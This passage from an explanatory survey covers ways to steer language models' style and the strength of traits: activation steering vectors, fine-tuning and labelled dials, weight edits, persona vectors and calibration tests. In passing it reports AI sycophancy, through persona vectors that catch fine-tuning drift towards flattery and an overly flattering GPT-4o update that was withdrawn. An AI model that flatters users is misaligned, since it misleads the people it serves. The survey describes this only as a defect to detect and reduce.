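Here f is 1 if the input meets the condition and 0 if it doesn't. To decide, the software measures how closely the activation h lines up with c, on a scale from 0 to 1, and compares the result with a threshold. If c is (0, 1, 0), for example, the activation (1, 1, 1) scores 0.58 and (2, 0.5, 1) scores 0.22. With a threshold of 0.5, the software steers only the first.

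The researchers used a search to choose the threshold, the layer, and whether to steer when scores were above or below the threshold. On Hermes 2 Pro, an open model with 8 billion parameters, the conditional vector raised refusals of harmful prompts from 19.3 to 83.3 percent, while refusals of harmless ones rose only from 1.0 to 2.4 percent. They also combined conditions, so that a model refused hate speech or requests for legal opinions, and reversed them, so that it refused everything outside one subject. Reversing worked better for hate speech than for legal opinions, which are harder to distinguish from other requests.

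With such a test, a formality vector could be turned off for a user's emails, an exception that OpenAI's "Professional" prompt makes in one sentence. Lee and colleagues built their subject conditions from 700 prompts in each of six categories, and a model generated most of the prompts. They report that most of their experiments take less than an hour to reproduce, and that the search takes up most of that time.

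### What preparation costs

Example data is cheap because language models can write it. AxBench uses 144 examples per concept at less than $0.00006 each, or less than a cent per concept. Xu and colleagues, who built a test of how specific a steering target can be, used 70 pairs per concept to make the vectors and 5 to choose the steering strength. They also had annotators check the data, and checking costs far more than generating it.

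Calculating a vector from averages also takes little computation, because the model only has to read the examples. Panickssery and colleagues needed less than five minutes on one graphics processor, while fine-tuning the same model on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two. Training a vector takes more computation and more decisions. For RePS, Wu and colleagues ran 72 trials to choose the training settings for each combination of method and objective on the smaller models, and 168 on the larger ones.

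Finding a good coefficient usually takes more effort than computing the vector. For each concept in AxBench, Wu and colleagues tried 14 coefficients on ten instructions, and an LLM judge scored the 140 replies. They used half of the instructions to choose the coefficient and the other half to test it.

Ramp Labs' *How we built Steer, our interpretability playground* describes the same work for a public demo, in which people choose a concept and chat with a model that keeps bringing it up. The team computed each vector from about 70 pairs of sentences. At first, they chose three strengths for one concept and reused them for all the others. This failed because a strength that gently steered the model towards expense management could make it incoherent when the concept was 17th-century Dutch painting. Their model, Qwen 2.5 7B, also switched to Mandarin when they set the strength too high.

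When they switched to Gemma 3 27B, they had to choose the layers and strengths again. They generated 1,280 replies, covering eight sets of layers, five strengths, four concepts and eight prompts. Steering early layers damaged grammar, and steering late ones caused repetition. Steering five layers spread through the middle kept replies coherent even at the highest strength tested, but steering all 38 candidate layers at less than half that strength made 73 percent of replies unusable. Little carries over between models, since a coefficient of 0.55 ended up as the "strong" preset on Qwen but the "low" preset on Gemma. A user can at least try a prompt on a new model without any preparation.

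Once the vector is ready, it saves some memory and a little computation compared with a prompt. In *On representation steering*, Wu estimates that a vector takes up about 0.02 percent as much memory as a 4,096-token conversation, and a 100-token instruction about 2.5 percent, though the vector takes extra effort to integrate into a system. Hosting the model can cost much more than either. Ramp Labs couldn't justify keeping processors running all day for an experiment, so they had to cut Gemma's loading time from one or two minutes to between 5 and 12 seconds.

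### Who can reach the activations

Even with an open model, standard software often makes it hard to change the activations. vLLM, a major open-source program for serving language models, offers little control over their internal states, so Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) built a plug-in that adds it. Another add-on, the *vLLM plugin for interacting with activations during inference*, lets each request use its own steering vector. Because vLLM processes tokens from many requests together, the plug-in has to keep track of which tokens belong to which request.

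People can also steer models they run on their own computers. The programmer antirez built steering into DwarfStar 4, a program for running the open model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Goedecke reports that, shortly after release, its steering feature offered little more than a control for verbosity, which users could also adjust by prompting. Guide Labs designed a model, Steerling-8B, specifically for steering. Nguyen (2026) reports in *Steering Interpretable Language Models* that people can add, suppress and combine its learned concepts while it runs.

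Customers of commercial services have had few such options. The start-up Goodfire offered one based on sparse autoencoder features. Its November 2024 post, *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*, describes a business adjusting conciseness and technical detail separately for ten groups of customers instead of maintaining ten prompts. Goodfire announced in February 2026 that it had deprecated the interface and the demo.

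The Decoder's *Anthropic's "Beta Steering API" offers developers a sneak peek* reports a test in which Anthropic let developers strengthen some of Claude's internal features in return for feedback. The API doesn't seem to have become a general product. Goedecke pointed out in 2026 that only OpenAI could offer steering vectors for its GPT-5.5. He suspects that the big labs have little use for steering because they can train a model to behave as they want.

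One start-up, CTGT, claims to sell something similar. Cyril's *Launch HN* announcement (2025) presents Mentat, a service that uses "feature-level intervention" to correct errors and enforce a company's policies. The announcement is promotional, and it describes a compliance tool, not style controls. For now, a business that wants to give its users a formality slider connected to activations will probably have to run an open model itself.

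### Sharing the work

Whoever prepares the steering vector takes over most of the work of knowing and describing the desired behavior, and all of the calibration. A developer can do this once for a million users, so the work per user is tiny. Users who share a vector can still each have their own coefficient.

A steering vector depends on how whoever prepared the examples understands the trait. If a language model wrote the formal examples, the vector reflects what that model treats as formal, which might include long sentences that a user dislikes. Moving the slider makes this version of formality stronger or weaker, but it can't remove just the long sentences. To do that, the user needs another control or a written instruction.

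Sharing the work of making a steering vector makes the most sense for traits that many people want. Canaverde and colleagues found 1,446 different instructions in real conversations. At AxBench's rates, the example data for all of them would cost less than $13, but choosing the coefficients would take about 200,000 scored replies for each model. A developer might do this for traits like warmth or length. Someone who wants replies without pronouns would probably have to make the vector themselves, when they could type the instruction in a few seconds.

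## How does fine-tuning set a behaviour or build in a dial?

A developer who wants every user to get a formal assistant can train the model to write formally, without using a vector or a slider. Users then don't have to ask for formality, but they get whatever degree of it the training produced unless the developer has built in a way to adjust it.

### Making a behaviour the default

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects requests along with replies in the wanted style, and training adjusts the weights to make those replies more probable. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025), which steers models towards emotions and personality traits, uses the standard loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

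L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | c, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here c is the request and xₜ is the t-th token of the example reply. If the model gives "Dear" a probability of 0.1 at the start of an email, that token adds 2.3 to the loss. At a probability of 0.5, it adds 0.7. Since the requests don't mention formality, the model learns to write formally in response to ordinary requests.

Preference training also shows the model what to avoid. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare replies, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to write replies that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the second model and trains on the pairs themselves. For a request x with a better reply y⁺ and a worse reply y⁻, the loss is

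L = −log σ(β [log (p(y⁺ | x) / p₀(y⁺ | x)) − log (p(y⁻ | x) / p₀(y⁻ | x))])

where p₀ is the model before training and σ again maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of a formal reply by 2 and lowered that of a casual one by 1. The bracket is then 3, and with β at 0.1 the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.55. A larger β makes the loss level off after a smaller change, which keeps the model closer to where it started.

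Full fine-tuning and adapter training can both change every weight, but an adapter has far fewer numbers to train. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table of weights, the LoRA adapters in *Psychological Steering* train less than 2 percent as many numbers as full fine-tuning would.

*Psychological Steering* makes a trait stronger by training for more steps, which takes the model further from its original behaviour. A developer could save the adapter at three points and offer three levels of cheerfulness, but a user who wanted a level between two of them would need some way to scale or mix the adapters.

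A trained default can also be less consistent than an instruction. In *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing*, Xu and Sheng (2026) used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct in eight styles, including happy, concise, French and rap, with 10,000 GPT-4 examples for each. An LLM judge found the intended style in 82 percent of replies after DPO, compared with 99 percent when a system prompt specified the style. Xu and Sheng think DPO teaches models to apply a style selectively, so the models fall back on neutral writing in unfamiliar situations.

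Users who dislike a default have to notice it and write an instruction against it. A mistake in training also reaches every user at once, as happened with the overly flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

### Training on labelled examples

A developer can make a trained behaviour adjustable by putting the setting into the training examples. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, score each example reply from 0 to 9 on seven attributes and write the scores out as text, such as "quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9". The loss is the same as in supervised fine-tuning, except that the model also sees the scores v:

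L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | v, x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

This lets the model learn from bad replies without adopting them as its default, because those replies have low quality scores. After training, the user or the software chooses v.

The scores originally came from people who rated conversations for the Open Assistant project. Dong and colleagues trained one model to predict those ratings and used it to label about 349,000 more conversations, then trained a second model on the labelled replies. Finally, they had the second model write new replies with quality set to 9 and scored them. They trained it again using the actual scores, which did not always match the ones requested.

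The resulting dials worked unevenly. On 100 provocative prompts, turning the toxicity dial from 0 to 9 raised the average score from a separate toxicity classifier from 0.063 to 0.104, on a scale that runs to 1. More than half of the increase came between settings 0 and 3. For humour, the researchers give two examples. Asked for a joke, the model said at settings up to 6 that it didn't know any, and at 9 it told one. Asked for a good way to spend a day, it gave a plain list at low settings. At 6 it added a reminder to brush one's teeth, and at 9 it answered "By spending it with you, of course!"

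Even with better labels, some dials were more useful than others. For *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) had about 200 annotators rate 37,120 replies from 0 to 4 on attributes that included verbosity and complexity, then trained Llama 2 70B with those ratings. Turning up verbosity lengthened the average reply from 422 to 1,125 characters, but turning up complexity raised the reading level only from grade 8.5 to 9.1. Reading level may miss part of the change, because it is based on the length of words and sentences, while the annotators rated intellectual depth. For example, at the high setting, an explanation of gravity included the curvature of spacetime, an advanced idea that can be described in short words.

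One weakness lies in the training itself. As *HelpSteer2* (2024) points out, nothing in the original method enforces the requested values. The model learns to predict replies that carry a label of 6, but nobody checks whether its own reply to a request for 6 would earn a 6. SteerLM 2.0 adds that check. The model writes several replies to each request, and training moves it towards the distribution given by Bayes' rule, where a stands for the requested values:

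P(y | a, x) ∝ P(a | x, y) · P(y | x)

The first factor is the probability that reply y has the requested values, and the second is the probability that an ordinary model would write y. A reply therefore needs to fit the setting and be a plausible answer.

Users can also set priorities instead of target values. In Directional Preference Alignment, a method from 2024, the prompt contains weights, such as 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.6 for verbosity, and training favours replies with the highest weighted total. A reply that scores 8 for helpfulness and 2 for verbosity gets 0.8 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 7.6. One that scores 6 on both gets 8.4, so it is preferred. With all the weight on helpfulness, the first reply would be preferred. Weights suit someone who knows which quality matters more, but they don't tell the user how long the reply will be.

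All of these settings reach the model as text, much like "Formality: 7 out of 10" in an ordinary prompt, but during training the model has seen thousands of examples of what each number means. Training also fixes the list of attributes. SteerLM's list doesn't include formality, so a user who wants less of it has no setting to change.

### A separate channel for the settings

Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, apply this idea during pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. They also keep the settings out of the prompt. Their model, Mancelle-3B, has a second network that takes a list of features and passes its result to the part that generates text. The text can't alter that result.

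To make the lists, Castillo and colleagues cut documents into segments of about 256 tokens and used a sparse autoencoder to find which features were present in each one. They filtered and grouped the autoencoder's 65,536 features into 844 units, each with a description in words. As Mancelle is trained to predict a segment, it is given a list of some of the units present in the segment and some that are absent. The list lowers the minimum possible loss from H(Y | C) to H(Y | C, F), where H is the remaining uncertainty about the segment Y, C is the text so far, and F is the list. The model can gain that advantage only by using the list. Castillo and colleagues also spliced unrelated passages together so that the preceding text would help less.

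When nobody is steering, Mancelle predicts the features of its own next segment and uses those predictions. To steer it, software blends the predictions with a target, which can come from examples or from a one-sentence description. Matching the sentence to the units' descriptions produced targets with a cosine similarity of only 0.03 to those computed from examples, where 1 means the same direction. A small learned correction raised this to 0.41.

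For comparison, Castillo and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open model of similar size. Mancelle expressed the wanted concepts more strongly than Pythia did with a plain prompt, a LoRA adapter or either of two kinds of steering vector. It also beat a version of Pythia trained on SteerLM-style labels. But Pythia steered more strongly than Mancelle when trained to follow written steering instructions, though Castillo and colleagues say this comparison favours Pythia. If strength is all that matters, a developer may do better to teach a model to follow prompts.

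Mancelle steered about as strongly as prompts did on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, but its replies were worse overall. It scored 35 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against Qwen's 57 percent, after training on less than 5 percent as many tokens. Labelling took 5 to 10 percent of the computing budget, and the share was that low only because the researchers repeated a small set of documents nearly ten times. With fresh documents throughout, labelling would have needed about half as much computation as pretraining.

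### Mixing and scaling weights

With an existing model, it's easier to build the dial after training, by doing arithmetic on the weights. Personalized soups, a method from 2023, trains a separate version of the model for each preference and averages them:

W = λ₁W₁ + λ₂W₂ + …

With λ₁ = 0.7 for a concise version and λ₂ = 0.3 for a friendly one, the mixture should be mostly concise and a little friendly. A few trained versions can provide any number of mixtures.

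*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, from 2026, starts with two small fine-tunes, one that produces a behaviour and one that produces its opposite. Subtracting one set of weight changes from the other gives a direction that developers can add in any amount:

W becomes W + m(ΔW⁺ − ΔW⁻)

The subtraction should cancel much of what the two fine-tunes share, as with the contrasting examples for a steering vector. In tests that included sycophancy, this method often carried over to unfamiliar inputs better than activation steering before damaging the model's general abilities.

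Adapters allow the same adjustment through a multiplier, which can take any value, unlike the number of training steps. Someone has to test which values keep the text readable, as with a steering coefficient.

### Turning descriptions into weights

A developer who already has a good system prompt can use it to produce the training data. In prompt distillation, one copy of the model sees the system prompt s and another copy doesn't. Training moves the second copy's predictions towards the first's by minimising

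L = Σₜ KL(p₀(· | s, x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ‖ p(· | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))

where KL measures how far apart two sets of next-token probabilities are. If the prompted copy gives "Dear" a probability of 0.6 and the unprompted copy gives it 0.1, training pushes the 0.1 upwards. Eventually the model behaves roughly as if it had read the prompt. Users no longer have to repeat the prompt, but they can't read or edit it either. To change one sentence of it, the developer has to train again.

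Training a network to generate the weights avoids a new training run for each description. Text-to-LoRA (2025) turns a task description into an adapter in a single pass, much as HyperSteer turns a description into a steering vector. *Program-as-Weights* (Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to small jobs like spotting the important lines in a log or repairing malformed data files. A 4-billion-parameter model compiles the written specification into a compact set of weights, which a 0.6-billion-parameter model uses to do the job on the user's own computer.

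Someone still has to describe the behaviour for any of these generators. If the description omits something, the generated weights probably will too, and the omission is harder to find in weights than in a prompt.

### Traits that shift without anyone asking

Fine-tuning a model to change one behaviour can also change others. For example, training it on friendly replies might make it more sycophantic. Persona vectors, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025, can help detect and reduce such shifts.

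According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a plain-language description of the trait. An automated process uses the description to generate one group of replies with the trait and another without it. The persona vector is the difference between the model's average activations for the two groups, much as in other kinds of activation steering.

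To monitor a trait, developers can compare average activations before and after fine-tuning and measure how far they have moved along its vector v:

shift = (h_after − h_before) · v / |v|

For the formality vector (2, 0, −1) from the earlier example, suppose the average activation moves from (1, 1, 1) to (1.5, 1, 0.5). The change is (0.5, 0, −0.5) and the shift along the vector is about 0.67, so the model has probably become more formal. The Anthropic researchers found that shifts like this correlated with unwanted changes in traits such as sycophancy. They could also use the vectors before training to predict which data would cause such changes.

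One remedy is to steer with a negative coefficient after training. The other is to add the unwanted trait's vector during training. If the vector already supplies the sycophancy that the examples call for, training changes the weights less to produce it, and much of the sycophancy disappears when the developer removes the vector afterwards. The researchers found that this reduced the unwanted shifts. This method works only for traits that somebody thought to make a vector for.

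### Where weight edits and steering vectors meet

Researchers can also change the weights without any training, by using a direction they found in the activations. For their own method, Xu and Sheng ran 10,000 instructions with and without a system prompt for a style, averaged the difference in activations and scaled it to length 1. They then used this direction r to edit every table W that writes into the residual stream:

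W becomes W + α r rᵀ W

The edit amplifies the part of a layer's output that lies along r. In the three-number example, an output of (1, 1, 1) has a component of (0.4, 0, −0.2) in the formal direction. With α = 1.2, the edit adds 1.2 times that component, giving (1.48, 1, 0.76). An output of (0, 1, 1) has a component in the casual direction, so the same edit makes it more casual, giving (−0.48, 1, 1.24). A steering vector would push both outputs towards formality by the same amount.

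Xu and Sheng describe their edit as more consistent than system prompts, but their figures support this only for mixtures of styles. On single styles, the edited Llama model showed the style in 95 percent of replies, against 99 percent for system prompts, and its replies scored slightly lower for quality (7.13 against 7.62 out of 10). On mixtures, such as pessimistic and poetic, it reached 92 to 95 percent, against 75 percent for prompts. The edit worked best with α between 1.1 and 1.4. At 1.0, the style appeared in only 45 percent of replies and quality, oddly, fell to 5.23, so the dial's usable range seems narrow. The method also failed on very specific characters. When asked to be a botanist specialising in subtropical orchids, the edited model was inconsistent and lacked the expertise that a prompt brought out.

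Adding steering directions together may not combine their effects. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained two steering vectors that each worked for one task but whose sum steered for an unrelated third. He also trained a single vector that steered for four different tasks at four different strengths. These results give developers a reason to test mixtures and intermediate settings, though they don't show how often ordinary vectors have such effects, because Hewitt set out to make vectors that did.

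The overlap between weights and activations drew wide attention in November 2026 after *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026). Takehi and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to improve the maths of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small open model, without training it. Astra changed 0.016 percent of the weights, and Qwen's score on MATH-500, a 500-problem maths test, rose from 7.9 to 48.1 percent. The paper presented this as a language model directly reading and writing weights.

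Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, takes the edit apart. Qwen tended to repeat the same lines until it ran out of space, which happened on 93 percent of the problems. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive piece of reasoning and a looping version of it. The difference between their average activations gave it a loop direction, u. It then edited the tables at the end of two MLPs. Each column wⱼ of such a table is a list of numbers that one neuron adds to the residual stream, in proportion to that neuron's activity hⱼ. Astra changed the columns like this:

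wⱼ becomes wⱼ − α(u · wⱼ)u

At α = 1, a column no longer pushes towards looping. At α = 6, a column that used to push by 1 pushes by 5 the other way. Astra tried several versions on training problems:

| Edit | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
| All columns, α = 1 | 33% |
| All columns, α = 3 | 48% |
| A random direction instead of u | 12.5% |
| The 64 columns per layer that wrote the most u on looping text, α = 6 | 55% |

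Every changed column moves along the same direction u, so at each edited layer the edit adds (v · h)u to the residual stream, where v lists how much each column changed. This has the form of activation steering, written αv earlier, with u as the direction and v · h as a strength that depends on the text. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, reach the same conclusion and call the edit a special case of context-dependent activation steering. They improved on it by training the part that sets the steering strength. Barry replaced Astra's eight-hour search for v with a standard optimisation that takes minutes, and matched its results while changing an eighth as many weights.

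In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe each MLP neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on, since it adds a fixed list of numbers in an amount that depends on the text. They found that neurons picked for their effects could steer a model about as well as trained methods. A developer can therefore store a control in the weights that acts only where it's needed and requires no extra software at the time of use. Users can't adjust its strength unless the developer gives them access to the multiplier.

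Astra's edit mostly removed an obstacle rather than adding ability. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports that on Gemma 3 270M, a Google model that rarely loops, Astra's edits raised the maths score only from 6.8 to at most 7.7 percent. It also reports an independent test in which the unedited Qwen scored 44 to 52 percent with its "thinking" mode off. That is the default, so a user who left the setting alone would have got about the same accuracy without Astra's edit.

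## How exactly can the strength of a trait be set?

Making a language model write more formally is easier than making it write at a chosen level of formality. A user who sets a formality slider to 7 out of 10 wants that level, and text that is simply more formal may not be enough.

### What a good dial needs

Suppose an assistant has a formality dial that runs from 0 to 9. Its levels should be in order, so that replies at level 7 are more formal than replies at level 6. The dial should also be calibrated, so that a request for level 7 produces a reply at level 7, and consistent, so that level 7 means about the same for a question about pizza as for one about tax. It needs enough range to cover the formality of both a text message and a contract, and replies should still answer the question at every level.

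A dial can do well on one count and badly on another. If settings 0 to 9 produced formality levels of 4.0, 4.1, 4.2 and so on up to 4.9, the order would be perfect, and so would the correlation between the setting and the result. A user would see almost no difference. The slope exposes the problem. For requested levels t and measured levels a(t), with averages t̄ and ā, it is

slope = Σ (t − t̄)(a(t) − ā) / Σ (t − t̄)²

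This is the average change in the result for each step of the dial. It should be 1, and here it is 0.1.

Poor consistency also reduces the number of useful levels. Suppose the average formality at each setting is exactly right, but individual replies vary around it in a bell curve with a standard deviation of one level. A reply at setting 6 will then be more formal than a reply at setting 7 about one time in four.

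### An early test with ten levels

In 2024, Zhou and colleagues tested prompts and steering vectors against most of these criteria. They had GPT-4 write 1,500 queries, 300 for each of five traits: anger, happiness, formality, understandability and conciseness. Each query can be answered at any level of its trait. For example, someone can answer "Why did you use my personal items without asking for permission?" calmly or furiously.

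Since anger has no unit, they measured it through comparisons. GPT-4 read two replies and picked the angrier one, and the Elo system, which chess players know from their rankings, turned many such picks into ratings. Under Elo, the probability that the higher-rated reply wins depends only on the difference d between the ratings:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With a gap of 100 Elo points, the higher-rated reply should be picked 64 percent of the time. The ten anger levels are about 140 points apart, so GPT-4 should pick the angrier of two replies from neighbouring levels about 69 percent of the time. Neighbouring levels are therefore hard to tell apart, even for GPT-4, whose judgments define them. When people compared pairs of replies, their choices followed the Elo curve closely. The researchers measured conciseness by counting words.

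Calibration error is the average distance between the target ratings and the ratings a method achieves. The targets are evenly spaced between a minimum and a maximum. For example, if the mildest sample sentence on the anger scale is rated 860 and the angriest is rated 2,134, a request for level 5 should produce a rating of 860 + (5/9) × 1,274, or about 1,568.

The researchers first tuned both methods. For prompts, they tried 20 phrases per trait on separate questions, from "serenely peaceful" to "utterly livid, maximum anger", and kept the ten that worked best together. They chose the vector coefficients in the same way. The vectors came from representation engineering, an early form of activation steering that finds a direction in the model's responses to prompts about the trait.

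Both methods were tested on three models: Mistral 7B and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. Prompts had the lower calibration error in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and trait. For formality on the larger Llama, the error was 1.24 with prompts and 1.90 with vectors. Prompts were also more consistent in 11 of the 15 combinations. Conciseness was the clear exception, with reply length varying about three to five times as much with prompts as with vectors.

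When one fixed list of strength words (such as "a little bit", "somewhat" and "very") replaced the tuned phrases for every trait, GPT-4's calibration error rose from 0.45 to 1.76 for happiness and from 0.79 to 7.17 for conciseness. Phrases tuned on other models usually did worse too. For formality level 3, the best phrase was "highly inappropriate" for GPT-4 and "neutral" for Llama 2 70B. Even the order of the best phrases sometimes differed between models.

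Words of degree therefore need calibrating for each model, just as steering coefficients do. A user who types "slightly formal" hasn't calibrated the word "slightly", so the test overstates how well ordinary prompting works.

The result is also old. It comes from 2023 models, and researchers have since found better ways to compute steering vectors, so it can't settle which method sets strength better today. Later work has looked more closely at how models fail to follow a stated strength, and found that getting the levels in the right order is the easier part.

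### Words and numbers in a prompt

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, wrote prompts for nine levels of each of the Big Five personality traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. They combined 104 adjectives, such as "silent" and "talkative" for extraversion, with qualifiers such as "a bit", "very" and "extremely". They then had each model rate how well each of the 300 statements in a personality questionnaire described it.

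For 11 of the 12 models, the requested levels and the questionnaire scores had an average rank correlation of at least 0.80, where 1 means the order is always right. The models differed much more in how far their scores moved between the lowest and highest settings. The largest possible change was 4 points, from 1 to 5. The average change was 3.67 points for Flan-PaLM 540B, a large Google model, and only 0.78 for Mistral 7B Instruct.

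A questionnaire is a fairly easy test, because a model whose prompt describes someone extremely talkative only has to match that description to a statement like "I am the life of the party." Serapio-García and colleagues therefore also had four of the larger models, including GPT-4o, write social media posts from the same prompts, and a separate program rated the personality in the posts. The ratings also followed the order of the requested levels, though less closely than the questionnaire answers did, with an average rank correlation between 0.68 and 0.82, depending on the model.

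Some of that order may come from changing the adjective from "silent" to "talkative" rather than from the qualifiers. *SENSESHIFT* (2026) describes a small test in which GPT-4o-mini wrote positive, negative and neutral story endings, with and without "very" in the prompt. Including "very" made little difference to the scores from an automatic sentiment scorer. The endings rarely reached either extreme, and they leaned positive even when the prompt asked for negative ones.

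Numbers may be more dependable than such words, at least inside the model. In *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) asked 25 open models to copy out a neutral sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as bread. In some prompts they told the model to think about bread "at intensity 1 out of 4", and in others at 2, 3 or 4.

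To find a direction for bread, the researchers ran the prompt "Tell me about bread", took the activation at its last token and subtracted the average activation for 99 unrelated words. They measured how far the activations lay along this direction while the model copied the sentence. The rank correlation between the requested intensity and this measurement ranged from 0.35 to 1.00, with a median of 0.85.

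Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both scored 1.00. OpenAI's open models, GPT-OSS 20B and 120B, had the two lowest scores, and GLM 5.2, the largest model in the test with 744 billion parameters, scored only 0.50. Evidently, a bigger or newer model doesn't guarantee better control of this kind.

Intensifying words were less reliable. Compared with "think about bread", "think intensely about bread" raised the measurement substantially in GLM 4.7 Flash, had no clear effect in Gemma 3 27B and lowered it in Mistral Small 3.1. Kowalski and colleagues suggest that models may differ in how they represent adverbs like "intensely".

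A reader can't see any of this in the text, because the model writes the same sentence at every intensity and the researchers discarded trials in which it copied the sentence incorrectly. The experiment shows that many models can turn "3 out of 4" into a graded amount of something in their activations, but not that a request for formality of 3 out of 4 produces text at that level. The score also depends only on order, so even a tiny increase at each step gives a perfect 1.00. The researchers took the score from whichever layer had the best average order.

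### In order, but too close together

When researchers measure the text itself, a trait often changes much less than the user requested. In *From Words to Widgets*, Zhang and colleagues turn phrases in a prompt into sliders. They asked Qwen3-8B for settings such as "formality: 2/7", and GPT-5-mini then rated the strength of each trait on the same seven-point scale. The rating rose by an average of 0.32 for each level requested, or about one level for every three.

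Their own method keeps the phrase but takes the number out of the prompt. For each new token x, the model calculates its probabilities with the phrase and without it, and the software scales the difference:

log p_λ(x) = log p(x | without) + λ [log p(x | with) − log p(x | without)]

Suppose the phrase "in an enthusiastic tone" raises the probability of the word "thrilled" from 1 percent to 3 percent, a factor of 3. At λ = 2 the factor is 3², which gives 9 percent before the software rescales the probabilities to add up to 100 percent. At λ = 0.5 the factor is about 1.7, and at λ = 0 the phrase has no effect.

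This raised the average slope to 0.61 without training or examples, although it requires extra computation for every trait on every token. For anger, the slope rose from 0.17 to 0.81, but for friendliness it fell from 0.34 to 0.10. For generosity it ended slightly below zero, so raising that setting had no useful effect.

The effect levelled off at about λ = 3.33, so the slider that Zhang and colleagues later tested with users runs only from 0 to 3. They measured the slope of 0.61 over a much wider range, from −10 to 10, so the slider may be better or worse calibrated than that slope indicates.

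Training a model on numerical targets doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. In *You Can't Prefer Emotions You Don't Sample*, Kim and Khalid (2026) used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies, to teach Llama-3.1-8B to hit emotional targets. The targets were for valence, which runs from −1 (very unpleasant) to +1 (very pleasant), and arousal, which runs from calm to excited. For each target, the untrained model wrote several candidate replies, a separate program scored their emotion, and training favoured the candidates closest to the target.

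After training, the correlation between requested and achieved valence was 0.94, but the slope was only 0.26, and for arousal the slope was 0.13. A request for the most pleasant tone possible, +1, produced an average valence of about 0.19. The slope was no better when Kim and Khalid replaced the written target with a learned embedding, a list of numbers fed directly into the model.

They trace the weakness to the candidate replies. Most of the training targets were close to neutral, and even when the target was extreme, the most extreme candidate for a prompt averaged only about 0.22 from neutral on valence. Training can't favour an ecstatic reply if none of the candidates is ecstatic. Spreading the targets evenly and generating 16 more varied candidates per prompt raised the valence slope to 0.40, and to 0.44 on Qwen3-8B. The first version of Llama, asked to respond to a headline about an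 autism breakthrough with a valence of 0.44, wrote "That's a very encouraging development". The improved version began "I'm thrilled to hear about the latest breakthrough".

The true slopes may be somewhat higher than these. The scoring program was trained on mostly neutral texts, so it may underrate strong emotion, and no human readers checked its scores. It was also less accurate for arousal than for valence. Still, the results fit those of Zhang and colleagues on a different task. If a user asks for a little more warmth and sees no change, asking for a lot more may be sensible, since a shallow slope means that a small change in the request has little effect on the text.

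### A continuous coefficient with uneven effects

A steering coefficient can take any value, but the text can still change abruptly because the model has to choose whole words. Raising the coefficient may smoothly increase the probability of "Dear" while the model goes on writing "Hi", until "Dear" becomes the more likely word and the greeting suddenly changes. The change can still be gradual when averaged over many replies, but a user moving a slider sees one reply at a time.

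The coefficient also works only within a functional range, the set of values that change the trait without degrading the text. Beyond that range, the text degrades badly, as when Ramp Labs' Qwen model switched to Mandarin.

The three-number formality vector from earlier, (2, 0, −1), illustrates one possible reason for this. Adding it to the activation (1, 1, 1) with a coefficient of 0.5 gives (2, 1, 0.5), which still reflects much of the original. A coefficient of 5 gives (11, 1, −4). The result's cosine similarity to the vector, where 1 means the same direction, rises from 0.68 at the lower setting to 0.99 at the higher one. At that strength, activations for very different words are nearly alike, leaving later layers little information about the sentence to use.

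The number of usable levels depends on how far the trait can move before the text deteriorates and how much replies at the same setting vary. If the trait can move four points on a judge's scale and replies at one setting typically differ by a point, a user could tell apart perhaps four or five positions on a hundred-position slider.

Within the functional range, people usually expect a larger coefficient to produce more of the same trait. Chris Olah of Anthropic stated the underlying idea in 2024, that a model represents the intensity of a feature by how far its activation extends in that feature's direction. Hewitt disputes this as a general rule. His counterexample is the vector that steers for four different tasks, one at each of four strengths. One of the tasks is writing with negative sentiment. Moving the coefficient away from the strength for that task doesn't make the text more or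 less negative in any orderly way, because the next strength steers for a different task.

This example shows that the later layers of a common language model can respond in completely different ways to vectors that have the same direction but different lengths.

But Hewitt used training to search for a direction with this odd property, whereas averaging activations from formal and casual replies involves no such search. Hewitt expects the objection that his vectors are unnatural. He answers that averages of activations are odd too, that trained vectors steer better than averaged ones, and that anyone who relies on the distinction should define "natural" precisely.

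That is a fair objection to the claim that directions always work like volume controls, though Hewitt grants that some may be linear. Directions averaged from examples can have milder irregularities, such as the dip in quality at a strength of 1.0 in Xu and Sheng's weight edit.

### Aiming at a level

A fixed vector is also hard to calibrate. A condolence letter is usually more formal than a party invitation, so the same vector leaves them at different levels of formality. To bring both to level 7, the software would have to predict how formal each text would be without the vector and adjust the vector's strength accordingly.

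Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Attribute Intensity Control in Large Language Models via Targeted Representation Editing*, built a system called Pre-Control that does this. Preference training usually tries to make a score R(x) for the text x as high as possible. Pre-Control instead tries to minimise

(R(x) − τ)²

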